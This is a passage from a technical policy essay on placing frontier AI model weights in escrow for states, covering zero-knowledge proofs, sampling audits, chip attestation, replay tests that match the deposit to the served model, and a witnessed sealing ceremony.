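The SHA-256 rows cover only the hashing. AES takes roughly as many logical operations per byte, so a complete proof would take about twice as long, or about 450 years with Ligetron. Ten thousand machines could do that in just over two weeks, which a leading AI developer could afford. But Ligetron's proof for 2,048 bytes takes up 7.19 MB. At that rate, the hashing proofs alone would fill almost 10 petabytes, about 3,500 times the size of the model, and someone would have to check them all. Larger proofs or proofs about other proofs could reduce the total size,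 but they would take extra computation that these measurements don't include.

All these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Small tests include fixed overhead that would matter less in a large job, and Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak warn in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (2026) that published measurements often compare results from different tasks and hardware. Still, proving the encryption of a whole frontier model looks like a major research project for now, and a state should not make a deposit depend on such a proof.

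A cipher designed for proofs would make the proof faster. The depositor could use Poseidon, the proof-friendly hash, to turn K into a long stream of numbers and add them to the weights. Ligetron took 403 milliseconds for Poseidon2, a newer version, on inputs of about 500 bytes. At that rate, the whole file would take roughly 70 years. The true saving is probably larger, since fixed overhead takes up a large share of the time on such a short input. But the custodians would have to protect the weights for years with a cipher that has had far less scrutiny than AES. A flaw in the cipher would expose the model, whereas a flaw in a hash used for checking might only let a false file through.

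### Proving the key and sampling the weights

Khabbazian avoids a full proof by combining sampling with an erasure code. The seller encrypts the coded file with a fast cipher, then encrypts a few hundred randomly chosen pieces again with a slower method that makes proofs easy, and proves that both versions contain the committed data. The proof's size depends on the number of samples and hardly at all on the size of the file. The buyer also sees none of the sampled data before paying, whereas the audit of 2,000 opened chunks reveals 2 GB of weights.

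This scheme would be a poor choice for states, because it depends on elliptic curves and a secret set-up. But the same idea works with hashes and AES. The following design combines these published methods, and nobody appears to have built it.

The depositor shares K among the custodians with a publicly checkable proof, publishes a salted hash of K, and proves that the hash and the shares refer to the same key. With discrete-logarithm sharing, proving this link requires exponentiation inside a zero-knowledge proof, and Takahashi and Zaverucha estimate that a similar task would take tens of seconds. If states no longer trust elliptic curves, the depositor can encrypt the shares with a post-quantum scheme and use Takahashi and Zaverucha's method, though they tested it with a single custodian.

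The auditors then sample chunks. For each one, the depositor reveals the chunk key and proves that it is derived from the K that matches the published hash. At Ligetron's speed, 2,000 of these short proofs would take about five minutes. The proofs close the loophole in ordinary sampling, because the keys that worked in the audit must be the ones that the custodians can derive.

A depositor who wants to reveal no weights could keep the chunk keys secret and prove that each sampled chunk decrypts correctly. This is slow with 1 MB chunks, since 2,000 of them hold 2 GB. But the chance of finding damage depends on the share of chunks that are bad, so the parties could use 1 KB chunks instead. Two thousand of those hold only 2 MB, and the proofs would take roughly three hours on one machine. The hashes at the bottom of the tree would fill about 90 GB instead of 90 MB, which is still a small fraction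 of the model's size. Because the audit would reveal no weights, the parties could also repeat it for each new deposit without limiting the number of samples.

Hidden proofs require the beneficiary to trust complicated software, and a bug in it might let a false statement pass. Any competent programmer, however, can write a program to decrypt an opened chunk and compare two hashes. Cautious parties could therefore agree to open a few hundred chunks in full view and use hidden proofs for the rest.

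States could also have witnesses watch the machines encrypt the entire file. That covers every byte, including a single spoiled chunk, but states must trust the machines and trust that the witnesses noticed everything that mattered. The proofs about K are worth having in either case, since they require almost no resources and a government that did not witness the encryption can check them years later.

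## How can the deposit be matched to the model that users are served?

Proofs about keys can show that the custodians are able to open the weights behind the published plaintext root, but not that those weights are the ones used to serve customers. A restore test would catch a much weaker model by its scores, but a compressed copy or a slightly older version could score within the tolerances. To rule that out, someone has to compare the committed weights with the public service, which first requires the agreement to define "the model".

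### Which model counts as deployed

One product name can cover several sets of weights, as Fable 5's did. A service may also use a router, a program that picks a model for each request, or give some customers a full-precision copy and others a compressed one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how to detect such differences in paid AI services, and notes that a busy provider might reroute requests without meaning to deceive anyone. Developers also often alter a model after outside evaluators have tested it and before customers get it, as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

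*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) defines what a provider is supposed to run with a "specification" that lists the architecture, weights, number format, settings for randomness and random seed. An escrow agreement could add a date, the filters and a rule for choosing among models to that list. For example, the rule could select the weights that produced the most text sold under a product's name in a given month. The agreement could also require a separate root for every other model that the router or filters can call. If customers get a compressed copy, the deposit should hold the full-precision original and the exact recipe for compressing it, so that testers can reproduce what customers use.

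This definition leaves out models that no customer can use, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic were testing when they found the weaknesses in internet cryptography. A state that wants the developer's best model, released or not, has to say so in the agreement, and it can't check the deposit against the public service.

### Signed reports from the chips

The most direct evidence would come from the chips that serve the public. Some chips can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Such a chip can produce an attestation, a signed report of what it has loaded:

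1. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip hashes its software and the weights it loads, then signs the hashes together with the random number.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash of the weights with the plaintext root in escrow.

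A frontier model is spread over many chips, but each machine can report the hashes of its own chunks, and the inspector can combine them into the root of a Merkle tree. The inspector must also have examined the software, because a program could hash one file and run another. A report about a machine does not show that the machine serves customers, so the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area, and the signed report should include the key for that connection.

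The performance lost to protection is not a serious obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. Protection reduced total output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

Security is a bigger problem. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart called the technology "not production-ready yet, but it is very close", and estimated that it would be ready in one to four years. Nvidia's version then worked on only one chip at a time. Scher and Thiergart were unsure whether existing chips could resist a state, because Nvidia had not designed the protection to withstand advanced physical attacks and the chips had undergone little real-world testing. Their doubts proved justified in late 2025, when academic researchers published physical attacks on protected processors that let someone with access to the machine extract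 secret keys and forge attestations. In escrow, the developer owns the machines, and one extracted key would let it sign any hash.

Attestation also moves trust from the service provider to the chip manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues observe. This helps a customer who suspects a reseller of lowering quality to save money. It helps a foreign government worried about the US government much less, because Nvidia is an American company and the US could secretly order it to certify a false key.

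Attestations from present chips are therefore weak evidence when the adversary is a determined government. Better physical protection could make them stronger evidence. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. They think such a scheme could work within a few years, given a serious effort.

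### Replaying recorded answers

Without trusted chips, testers can compare the deposited model with the public service using saved answers. The beneficiary saves some of its own requests to the service, along with the answers. During the restore test, when the weights are readable in a secure room, the testers run the same requests on the committed weights and compare the results. The beneficiary should collect the answers itself, because a developer that supplied them could generate them with a weaker model it had deposited.

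Identical weights do not always give identical answers. Chips round to a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. A chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together.

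In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main reason that AI services give varying answers to the same request. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that batch size changes with the load on the service. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues report that Thinking Machines ran one request 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several paid services and to their own copies of two small models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

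One solution is to make the arithmetic repeatable. Thinking Machines released kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang team built on them. According to *Vosti* (2026), vLLM and DeepSeek have also put related modes into production. The early kernels slowed the service by about 20%, but *EigenAI* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 2%. Its outputs were identical on two separate H100 machines but never matched between an H100 and the older A100, so testers would need the same type of chip as the service.

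Special kernels may not be necessary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers rival states that would cheat on an AI agreement if they expected to get away with it. On unmodified software, Cankaya got results that were identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips were the same. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed weights that add partial sums in an unpredictable order. Most of the conditions that must match are fixed, so the developer would only have to log the batch size at each step.

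In Cankaya's experiments, the content of the other requests in a batch made no difference, so testers would not need to see other customers' data. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it can matter in models built from many experts, because an expert with limited capacity may not process a token if other requests have filled it. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, and confirmed that it works for a complete pass through a small model. If this can be done for frontier models, testers would not need the developer's type of chip, and any mismatch would mean that the weights or the reported settings were wrong.

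### Allowing for small differences

If exact replay is impossible, testers can measure how far the answers diverge. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a method called Token-DiFR. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a tester who knows the seed can add exactly the same noise. The tester feeds the saved answer through the committed weights and calculates, for each token,

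δ = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T g꜀).

Here v is the token with the highest total in the test, c is the token the customer received, ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise and T is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. If the two tokens are the same, the gap δ is zero. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and rounding differences usually produce small gaps because they change the chosen token only when the top totals are nearly equal. Different weights produce larger or more frequent gaps. Testers average δ over many tokens and compare the average with a limit based on honest runs. One mismatch does not affect the rest of the comparison, because the tester always continues from the customer's text.

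Other tests compare numbers from inside the model, which the service has to save as it answers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large numbers least. At most 28 of the 128 numbers differed in rough size when the same model generated and checked the text, compared with at least 125 when the models were different. The pass limit was 38. Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the internal numbers by multiplying them by a grid of random numbers that both sides know.

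| Test | What the service must record | What the test detected | Where it was weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues | Answers and seeds | Weights compressed to 4 bits, within 300 tokens; compressed working memory, usually within 1,000 to 5,000 | A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, for one model on mixed hardware |
| Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues | A short summary of internal numbers | Weights compressed to 4 bits, after 2 to 4 tokens | Compressed working memory took up to 20 tokens for one model |
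| TOPLOC, from Ong and colleagues | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Every change of model, all three altered prompts and 16-bit in place of 32-bit arithmetic, with no false alarms | 8-bit against 16-bit arithmetic, slight retraining and minor prompt changes |

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection with false alarms held to 1%. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit compression, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They tested models of up to 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, so a frontier model would need its own calibration. The weakness on temperature matters little for escrow, because the beneficiary can correct a wrong temperature setting.

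A more serious flaw is that saved internal numbers show only that a model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A developer could answer customers with its best model, then run those answers through the weaker deposited model to produce a matching record. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider trying to save money would gain nothing from this, since it would still have to run the correct model. But a depositor trying to hide its best model from escrow would probably accept the cost of running both.

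States should therefore prefer the test with shared seeds. It requires the developer to let customers set the seed and to disclose how its software picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues have not yet tested it with speculative decoding. (A zero-knowledge proof of each answer could in principle replace the replay, but it would take far more computation.)

### Comparing outputs alone

If a developer refuses to provide seeds or records, testers can still compare the restored deposit with the public service using only their outputs. They can put the same questions to both many times and check whether the answers follow the same statistical pattern.

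Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) developed an early test of whether two sources serve the same model. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, took an average of ten answers per passage, and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. If answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble the other source's, the sources probably differ. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed weights and for watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). They then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the output of 11 differed from that of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

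Cai and colleagues found that the method misses subtler substitutions. It usually failed to detect compressed 8-bit copies of smaller models. It did better with larger models, but was no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style also performed at chance, and were right about half the time. Benchmarks were little help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

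Newer tests can tell different models apart very accurately. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model five questions, each requiring a choice from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so 50 answers to each question show a recognisable pattern. They tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four models they examined most closely, at least 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

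This sensitivity also causes false alarms. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but told it to answer directly or use lower-case letters, or made a similar change, DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of the audits. The deposit and the service must therefore use the same system prompt and settings during the test. Miao and colleagues also tested only swaps between distinct models, so their results do not show whether five questions could distinguish a model from its compressed copy.

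Black-box tests are therefore a good first screen. A deposit that fails under matching settings is probably a different model, but one that passes could still be a compressed or lightly retrained version. The tests also take few enough resources to repeat every month, so the beneficiary could find out if the service had changed since the deposit.

A service that passes an identity check one week might fail it the next, because its operator can change the underlying model at any time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of unofficial resellers of AI models. Of the 24 services they tested, 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

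### One model for inspectors, another for customers

All these comparisons assume that the tested answers are typical. A dishonest developer could recognise inspectors' requests and answer them differently. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could spot well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues raise a similar problem with requests at temperature zero, which are convenient for inspectors because they need no shared seed. Few ordinary customers use that setting, so a provider could behave honestly only on those requests.

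In escrow, by contrast, a developer that had deposited its second-best model would want to give inspectors answers from that model while serving its best one to paying customers. This would succeed if the inspectors used a known government account or sent the same five questions 250 times, because the developer could then recognize their queries.

The remedy is to test ordinary traffic without warning. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) applies this principle to training a model partly on strangers' computers. Validators can check a random selection of the results, and because the strangers don't know which ones will be checked, they have a reason to be honest about all of them.

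An escrow scheme could work as follows, though nobody appears to have built one:

1. Each day the service publishes a salted Merkle root covering every request, answer, seed and batch size. Customers can check that the log includes their own conversations.
2. Weeks later, the developer and the beneficiary create a joint random seed, which selects conversations from the log.
3. The customers concerned are asked for permission only at this point, so the developer could not have known in advance who would agree.
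4. The developer brings its own copy of the weights to a secure room. The testers hash it to confirm that it matches the plaintext root, then replay the selected conversations. Nobody has to open the deposit.

If most customers were using a better model than the one in escrow, testers could detect it from a handful of conversations. A developer that served the better model only to a few favoured customers would be harder to catch. As with sampling chunks, testers would need 459 conversations for a 99% chance of including at least one from the better model if it handled 1% of conversations, or 90 if it handled 5%. With a 1% false alarm rate, the test would also flag four or five of 459 conversations that all came from the escrowed model, so testers should recheck any suspicious case with Cankaya's exact method.

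The developer could respond by leaving the favoured customers out of the log, and those customers might not complain, particularly if they were government agencies. Inspectors could compare the number of logged tokens with the developer's sales and data centre capacity, but a small amount of unlogged use might not be noticeable in those totals.

The developer could also defeat the sampling by giving every customer a weaker model and keeping a better one for its own staff. The deposit would then match the public service, and no test of that service would reveal the other model. Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and watching for economic effects that the known models can't explain. They caution that two of the most valuable uses of a secret model, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect from outside.

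## What can zero-knowledge proofs show about weights nobody may see?

A depositor can run the model in its own data centre and send the beneficiary a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer or reached a particular score. Any state can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and the weights never leave the developer. By contrast, replaying recorded conversations requires someone to load the readable weights in a secure room, and attestation requires trust in a chip manufacturer.

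### What is public and what stays hidden

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement:

- Everyone knows the model's architecture A, the input x, the output y and a commitment C to the weights.
- Only the depositor knows the weights W and the numbers that the model computes on the way from x to y.
- The verifier accepts if the proof shows that some weights W match C and make A turn x into y.

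The commitment is binding, so the depositor can't use one set of weights for one question and a better set for the next. According to Balan and colleagues, a zero-knowledge proof must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true statement, prevent a dishonest prover from convincing the verifier of a false one, and reveal nothing to the verifier except that the statement is true.

The architecture is public because the verifier needs it to know which calculations to check. A developer that treats its architecture as a trade secret could show it only to a few officials, but then nobody else could check the proof.

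### From a neural network to equations

Rounding varies between chips, but a proof needs exact arithmetic, so the depositor first converts the model to whole numbers with fixed rules for rounding. All calculations then use remainders after division by a prime, as in the key-sharing proofs. With the prime 23, for example, 25 and 2 count as equal, so a dishonest depositor could pass off one as the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and adds checks that keep every number in the calculation small enough to prevent this.

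Most of a model's work is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without redoing it. Suppose the inputs are 3, 1, 2 and 4, the hidden weights are 2, 5, 1 and 3, and the depositor says the result is 25.

1. The depositor splits each list in half and blends the halves, using the first half plus t times the difference between the two. The inputs become 3 − t and 1 + 3t, and the weights become 2 − t and 5 − 2t. It multiplies and adds them to get 11 + 8t − 5t², and sends this formula to the verifier.
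2. The formula gives 11 at t = 0, which is the sum for the first half, and 14 at t = 1, which is the sum for the second. The verifier checks that 11 + 14 = 25.
3. The verifier picks a random t, say 2, for which the formula gives 7. The blended inputs are now 1 and 7 and the blended weights are 0 and 1, so the depositor has to show that 1 × 0 + 7 × 1 = 7.
4. They repeat the process with a new unknown, s. The formula is s + 6s², which gives 0 at s = 0 and 7 at s = 1, and these add up to 7. The verifier picks s = 3, for which the formula gives 57. Only one blended input, 19, and one blended weight, 3, are left, and 19 × 3 = 57.

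The verifier can work out the 19 from the inputs but can't work out the 3, so the depositor uses the commitment to prove that the committed weights blend to 3. In a zero-knowledge version, the depositor also masks the formulas with random numbers and proves the last equation without revealing the 3.

If the depositor had claimed 26 instead of 25, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of t, so a random t would almost certainly leave the depositor with another false sum to defend. This would continue until the last step, where the check against the commitment would fail. Each round halves the lists, so a sum with a million terms needs 20 rounds.

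To check a whole model, the verifier starts from the model's answer. The sumcheck for the last layer ends with a statement about that layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs. The depositor proves that statement with another sumcheck, and this repeats layer by layer back to the question, which the verifier already knows.

Some steps in a model, such as turning scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. For these, the depositor proves that every input-output pair it used is in a public table of correct pairs. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the verifier computes this table, because a depositor that could choose the table could change the model's behaviour. Solberg's proof for a text of 4,096 tokens contains 108 billion table lookups.

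As in the key-sharing proofs, a hash usually replaces the verifier's random choices, so the depositor can produce the proof alone and any state can check it later.

### Proving a test score

A depositor that can prove a model gave one answer can also prove its test score, by proving many answers and that they were marked correctly. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues proposed that developers publish such proofs for models whose weights stay private, so that outsiders could verify the scores. Balan and colleagues included the idea in their 2025 framework as a way to show regulators how a model performs.

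Liang and colleagues added a timing rule that matters for escrow. The auditor chooses the type of test and the acceptable range of scores, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then reveals the test material. If the developer knew the questions earlier, it could train a weak model on the answers.

The beneficiary could cheat too, by waiting for the commitment and then choosing absurdly hard questions. An escrow agreement could prevent this with a second commitment, although nobody appears to have run such a test on a deposit:

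1. The parties agree on the subjects, the marking rules and the pass mark.
2. The beneficiary writes the questions and publishes a salted hash of them. An independent examiner confirms that they are of the agreed difficulty.
3. The depositor publishes its commitment to the weights.
4. The beneficiary reveals the questions, and the depositor publishes the model's answers.
5. The two sides create a joint random seed, which selects some of the answers. The depositor proves that the committed weights produced them.

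The last step saves most of the proving. If the real score is 70%, a depositor who wants to report 80% would have to replace at least one answer in ten with a better one from elsewhere. As with sampled chunks, requiring proofs for 44 randomly chosen answers would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one replacement. Marking needs no proof, because anyone can mark published answers.

Liang and colleagues instead score a model by the probability it gives to each actual next token in a text the auditor has chosen. The model processes the text only once, which takes far less computation than generating long answers. The score can also detect modest differences between models. They cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical texts reduced the average error on new texts of that kind from 1.32 to 0.99. But a model can be good at predicting text even if its developer hasn't yet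 trained it to follow instructions or use tools. A state that wants a working assistant should therefore also test the complete answers the model writes.

### How far is this from a full benchmark?

The best-known early system for large models, zkLLM (2024), took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, and the proof was about 200 KB. A year later, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) presented a faster method for small models, which proved a run of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in about 25 seconds according to Gong and colleagues, or 21.8 seconds according to Solberg.

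Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg's Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B (32.5 billion parameters) in 92.5 seconds on one chip. The proof took about 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes for comparison, processed 24 texts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds on one Nvidia H100. It used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token.

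Kimi K3, a frontier model, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. A benchmark with 500 questions would use five million tokens if each question required 10,000, including the model's reasoning. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the number of parameters used for each, Solberg's comparison of the systems gives the following estimates of proving time.

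| System and model tested | Time per parameter used, per token (trillionths of a second) | All 500 answers, on one chip | A sample of 44 answers, on one chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | 182 days | 16 days |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B (uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token) | 6.27 | 38 days | 3.3 days |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.69 | 4.2 days | 9 hours |
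| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 3.4 days | 7 hours |

Sable is less efficient on Qwen3-30B-A3B partly because it has to commit to all the experts, including those a token does not use. FlashProve's result is probably the best guide to Kimi K3, since the model it tested and Kimi K3 both use about 4% of their parameters for each token. Even at Sable's slower rate, 64 chips could prove all 500 answers in about 14 hours. At the $2.50 per chip-hour that Solberg quotes, this would cost about $2,300.

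*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a similar result for another system, Attestable. Its vendor reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, or about 0.6 trillionths of a second per parameter per token.

Any frontier developer could therefore supply the computing time, but these estimates leave out several difficulties. FlashProve was tested only on texts of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the token that follows the text. Sable proves whole answers, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. A depositor needs zero-knowledge proofs of whole answers in long texts, which neither system offers yet.

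Long texts also take more time per token, because most models compare each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 57% longer for one text of 16,384 tokens than for four texts of 4,096, and a text of 32,000 tokens exceeded the chip's memory. Tests in which a model works as an agent for hours can involve far longer texts. Xia and colleagues also found that memory is the first limit on what a system can prove, ahead of speed. As a partial remedy, *NanoZK* (2026) describes separate proofs for each layer, which many machines can produce at the same time.

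New architectures also need extra work. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) translates DeepSeek-V3, another large mixture-of-experts model, into a form suitable for proofs. Someone would have to do the same for the unusual attention layers in Kimi K3.

The prover needs to commit to the weights only once. FlashProve took 39 minutes to do this for 400.7 billion parameters, so 2.8 trillion would take about four and a half hours at the same rate. Liang and colleagues' system, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, would take at least four days. They estimate that proving a 13-billion-parameter model's score on 512 tokens would take 131 seconds, but they got this figure by adding separate timings of the main steps on artificial data.

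Their commitments also depend on elliptic curves, as zkLLM's do. If a depositor could break the curve, it could open one commitment to different weights for different questions and prove any score it liked. FlashProve and Sable use hashes instead, which makes them a better choice for states. Anthropic has published a computer-checked proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but it has tested the programs that implement the protocol rather than proving them correct. Since Anthropic could be a depositor, a cautious beneficiary would have its own programmers write the software that checks the proofs.

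### Proving the right file

The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, which may differ slightly from the one on sale. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg found that converting to whole numbers lowered scores by up to 1.6 percentage points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The simplest solution is to seal the whole-number version alongside the original, so the beneficiary would receive the exact model whose score the depositor proved. The pass mark should allow for the drop in scores.

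The commitment used in the proof must also refer to the sealed weights. Sable, for example, applies an erasure code to the weights before it builds a Merkle tree, so its root differs from the deposit's plaintext root. Restore testers could compute both roots from the same readable file. Without a restore test, the depositor would have to prove that both roots come from the same weights, which means hashing the whole file inside a proof.

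This may be more practical than the earlier estimates for SHA-256 suggested. Solberg measured 1.3 to 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block for BLAKE3, a newer hash function, on one data-centre chip. At that speed, the hashing part of the proof for 2.8 TB would take 16 to 34 hours instead of years. The measurement leaves out one shared step of the proof, and the system also does not yet hide the data.

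### Checking random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much cheaper method, which checks only a small part of the calculation:

1. The depositor runs the model, puts all the intermediate numbers in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
2. The verifier picks one of the output numbers at random.
3. The depositor opens that number, the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The verifier repeats this one calculation.
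4. The verifier picks one of the numbers from the previous layer and does the same again, until it reaches the input.

In a test on Llama-2-7B, committing to the intermediate numbers took 5.8 milliseconds, while producing a zkLLM proof on the same machine took 388 seconds. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB for zkLLM.

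The method works well against a provider that runs a different model. Llama-2-7B and its chat version differed measurably along every path the researchers tested. The researchers also tried to forge intermediate numbers that would fit the committed weights but lead to a false answer, and all of the roughly 3.5 million paths they checked exposed the forgery.

A more careful cheat could lower the risk of detection by falsifying a single number. In a layer that is N numbers wide, one random path would find it with a probability of at most 1/N. Layers in Llama-2-7B are typically 4,096 numbers wide, so the verifier would need about 19,000 paths for a 99% chance of detection. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs for those paths would total 64 GB, over four times the size of the model. It is unclear whether such a cheat could always turn one false number into a useful false answer, but the researchers describe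 full security for language models as an open problem.

The proofs also reveal weights. Roughly half of each 3.4 MB proof is weights and their hashes, so 500 proofs could expose up to 6% of Llama-2-7B. The researchers suggest a zero-knowledge version is possible, but they have not built one.

This approach suits a company that answers millions of questions and would face heavy penalties if a customer caught it cheating. A depositor, however, has to pass only a few tests and may have a government's resources behind it. Random paths could serve as a quick check on a depositor that agrees to reveal some weights, but a state should not rely on them for the score that decides whether it accepts a deposit.

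### Why the size of the model is the wrong thing to prove

Gong and colleagues show that a valid proof ties outputs to committed weights of a declared size, but does not establish that the model is as capable as its size suggests. Negotiators might ask for proof that the deposit contains, say, a model with two trillion parameters, because parameter counts are a common shorthand for capability. If the agreement specified only the architecture, a state could receive a valid proof and still be left with a weak model.

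A proof of performance is about what the beneficiary needs from the model. If a model correctly answers hard questions that its developer had never seen, it can do that kind of work, whatever its size. The score is weak evidence of its ability to do other kinds of work, so the questions should resemble the tasks the state wants it to do, such as translating laws or finding faults in software.

The pass mark is easier to set if the beneficiary asks the public service the same questions on the same day. The deposit then has to match the service's score, within a tolerance for chance and for the conversion to whole numbers. A fixed mark that was demanding when the parties signed the agreement might be easy for a mediocre model to reach two years later.

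Equal scores do not prove that the two models are the same. To show that they are, the depositor could try to prove that the committed weights produce the answers the beneficiary recorded from the public service. But converting the model to whole numbers changes some tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's converted model differed from its original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An honest deposit would therefore fail an exact comparison, and a looser one might let through a compressed or slightly older model.

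The comparison would be exact if the developer served customers the whole-number version. Solberg's software ran that version of Qwen2.5-32B slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version for a single user, but with 32 users it generated tokens at only 79% of the standard version's speed and took longer to process their prompts. Unless a developer accepts that loss of speed, replay and attestation establish identity more precisely and with less computation. A beneficiary could use either to confirm that the deposit matches the public service, and ask for a proof of performance if the developer won't let anyone load the weights for a restore test.

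## Who has to watch the weights being sealed and stored?

Sampling can miss a single spoiled chunk, and proofs about the key don't verify the weights. A beneficiary can check every byte if its engineers are present when the depositor seals the weights. Nobody appears to have held such a sealing ceremony for an AI model, so the version below combines procedures from internet security and nuclear arms control with the checks described earlier.

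The depositor's engineers, the custodians and at least one engineer from each beneficiary should attend, though states that trust one another could share a witness. One honest and competent witness is enough to expose a fault, provided that any witness can halt the ceremony. But every extra witness adds to the depositor's risk, because a single dishonest one could steal the weights.

### The ceremony in order

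| Step | What it establishes | What a cheat could do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors pick production servers at random and watch engineers copy the weights from them | The file comes from machines that serve customers | The depositor could bring a disk with a weaker model on it |
| Both sides hash the file, and the depositor publishes the plaintext root | Nobody can change the file later without detection | The depositor could test one file and seal another |
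| Independent testers run the restore test on an isolated cluster | The deposit works | The depositor could seal noise or leave out software |
| Each party contributes to a new key | Nobody can predict the key | Whoever supplied the random number generator could rig it and open the file early |
| The depositor's machine encrypts the file and hashes the result | Custodians know exactly which sealed file to store | Someone could swap the file on its way to the custodians |
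| The machine splits the key and writes one share to each custodian's smart card | No small group can open the file | Anyone holding the whole key could use, sell or destroy it |
| The cards rebuild the key, and the beneficiary's computer decrypts the sealed file and hashes the contents | The cards open the file, and it contains the tested weights | The depositor could encrypt noise or hand out useless shares |
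| The depositor wipes or destroys every machine that held the key or readable weights | No secrets leave in the equipment | A visitor could recover the weights from a discarded disk |

The parties make the key much as they made the joint seed for the sampling audit, by hashing their random numbers together. This time the numbers have to stay secret, so each party enters its own directly into the machine.

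If any six of nine custodians can rebuild the key, there are 84 possible groups of six. A computer that has read all nine cards can try every group in less than a second and then decrypt the whole file, which takes about 23 minutes for 2.8 TB at 2 GB per second. For people who trust what happened in the room, this check replaces both the sampling audit and the proofs about the key, but a state that joins the agreement later would still want the audit and the proofs.

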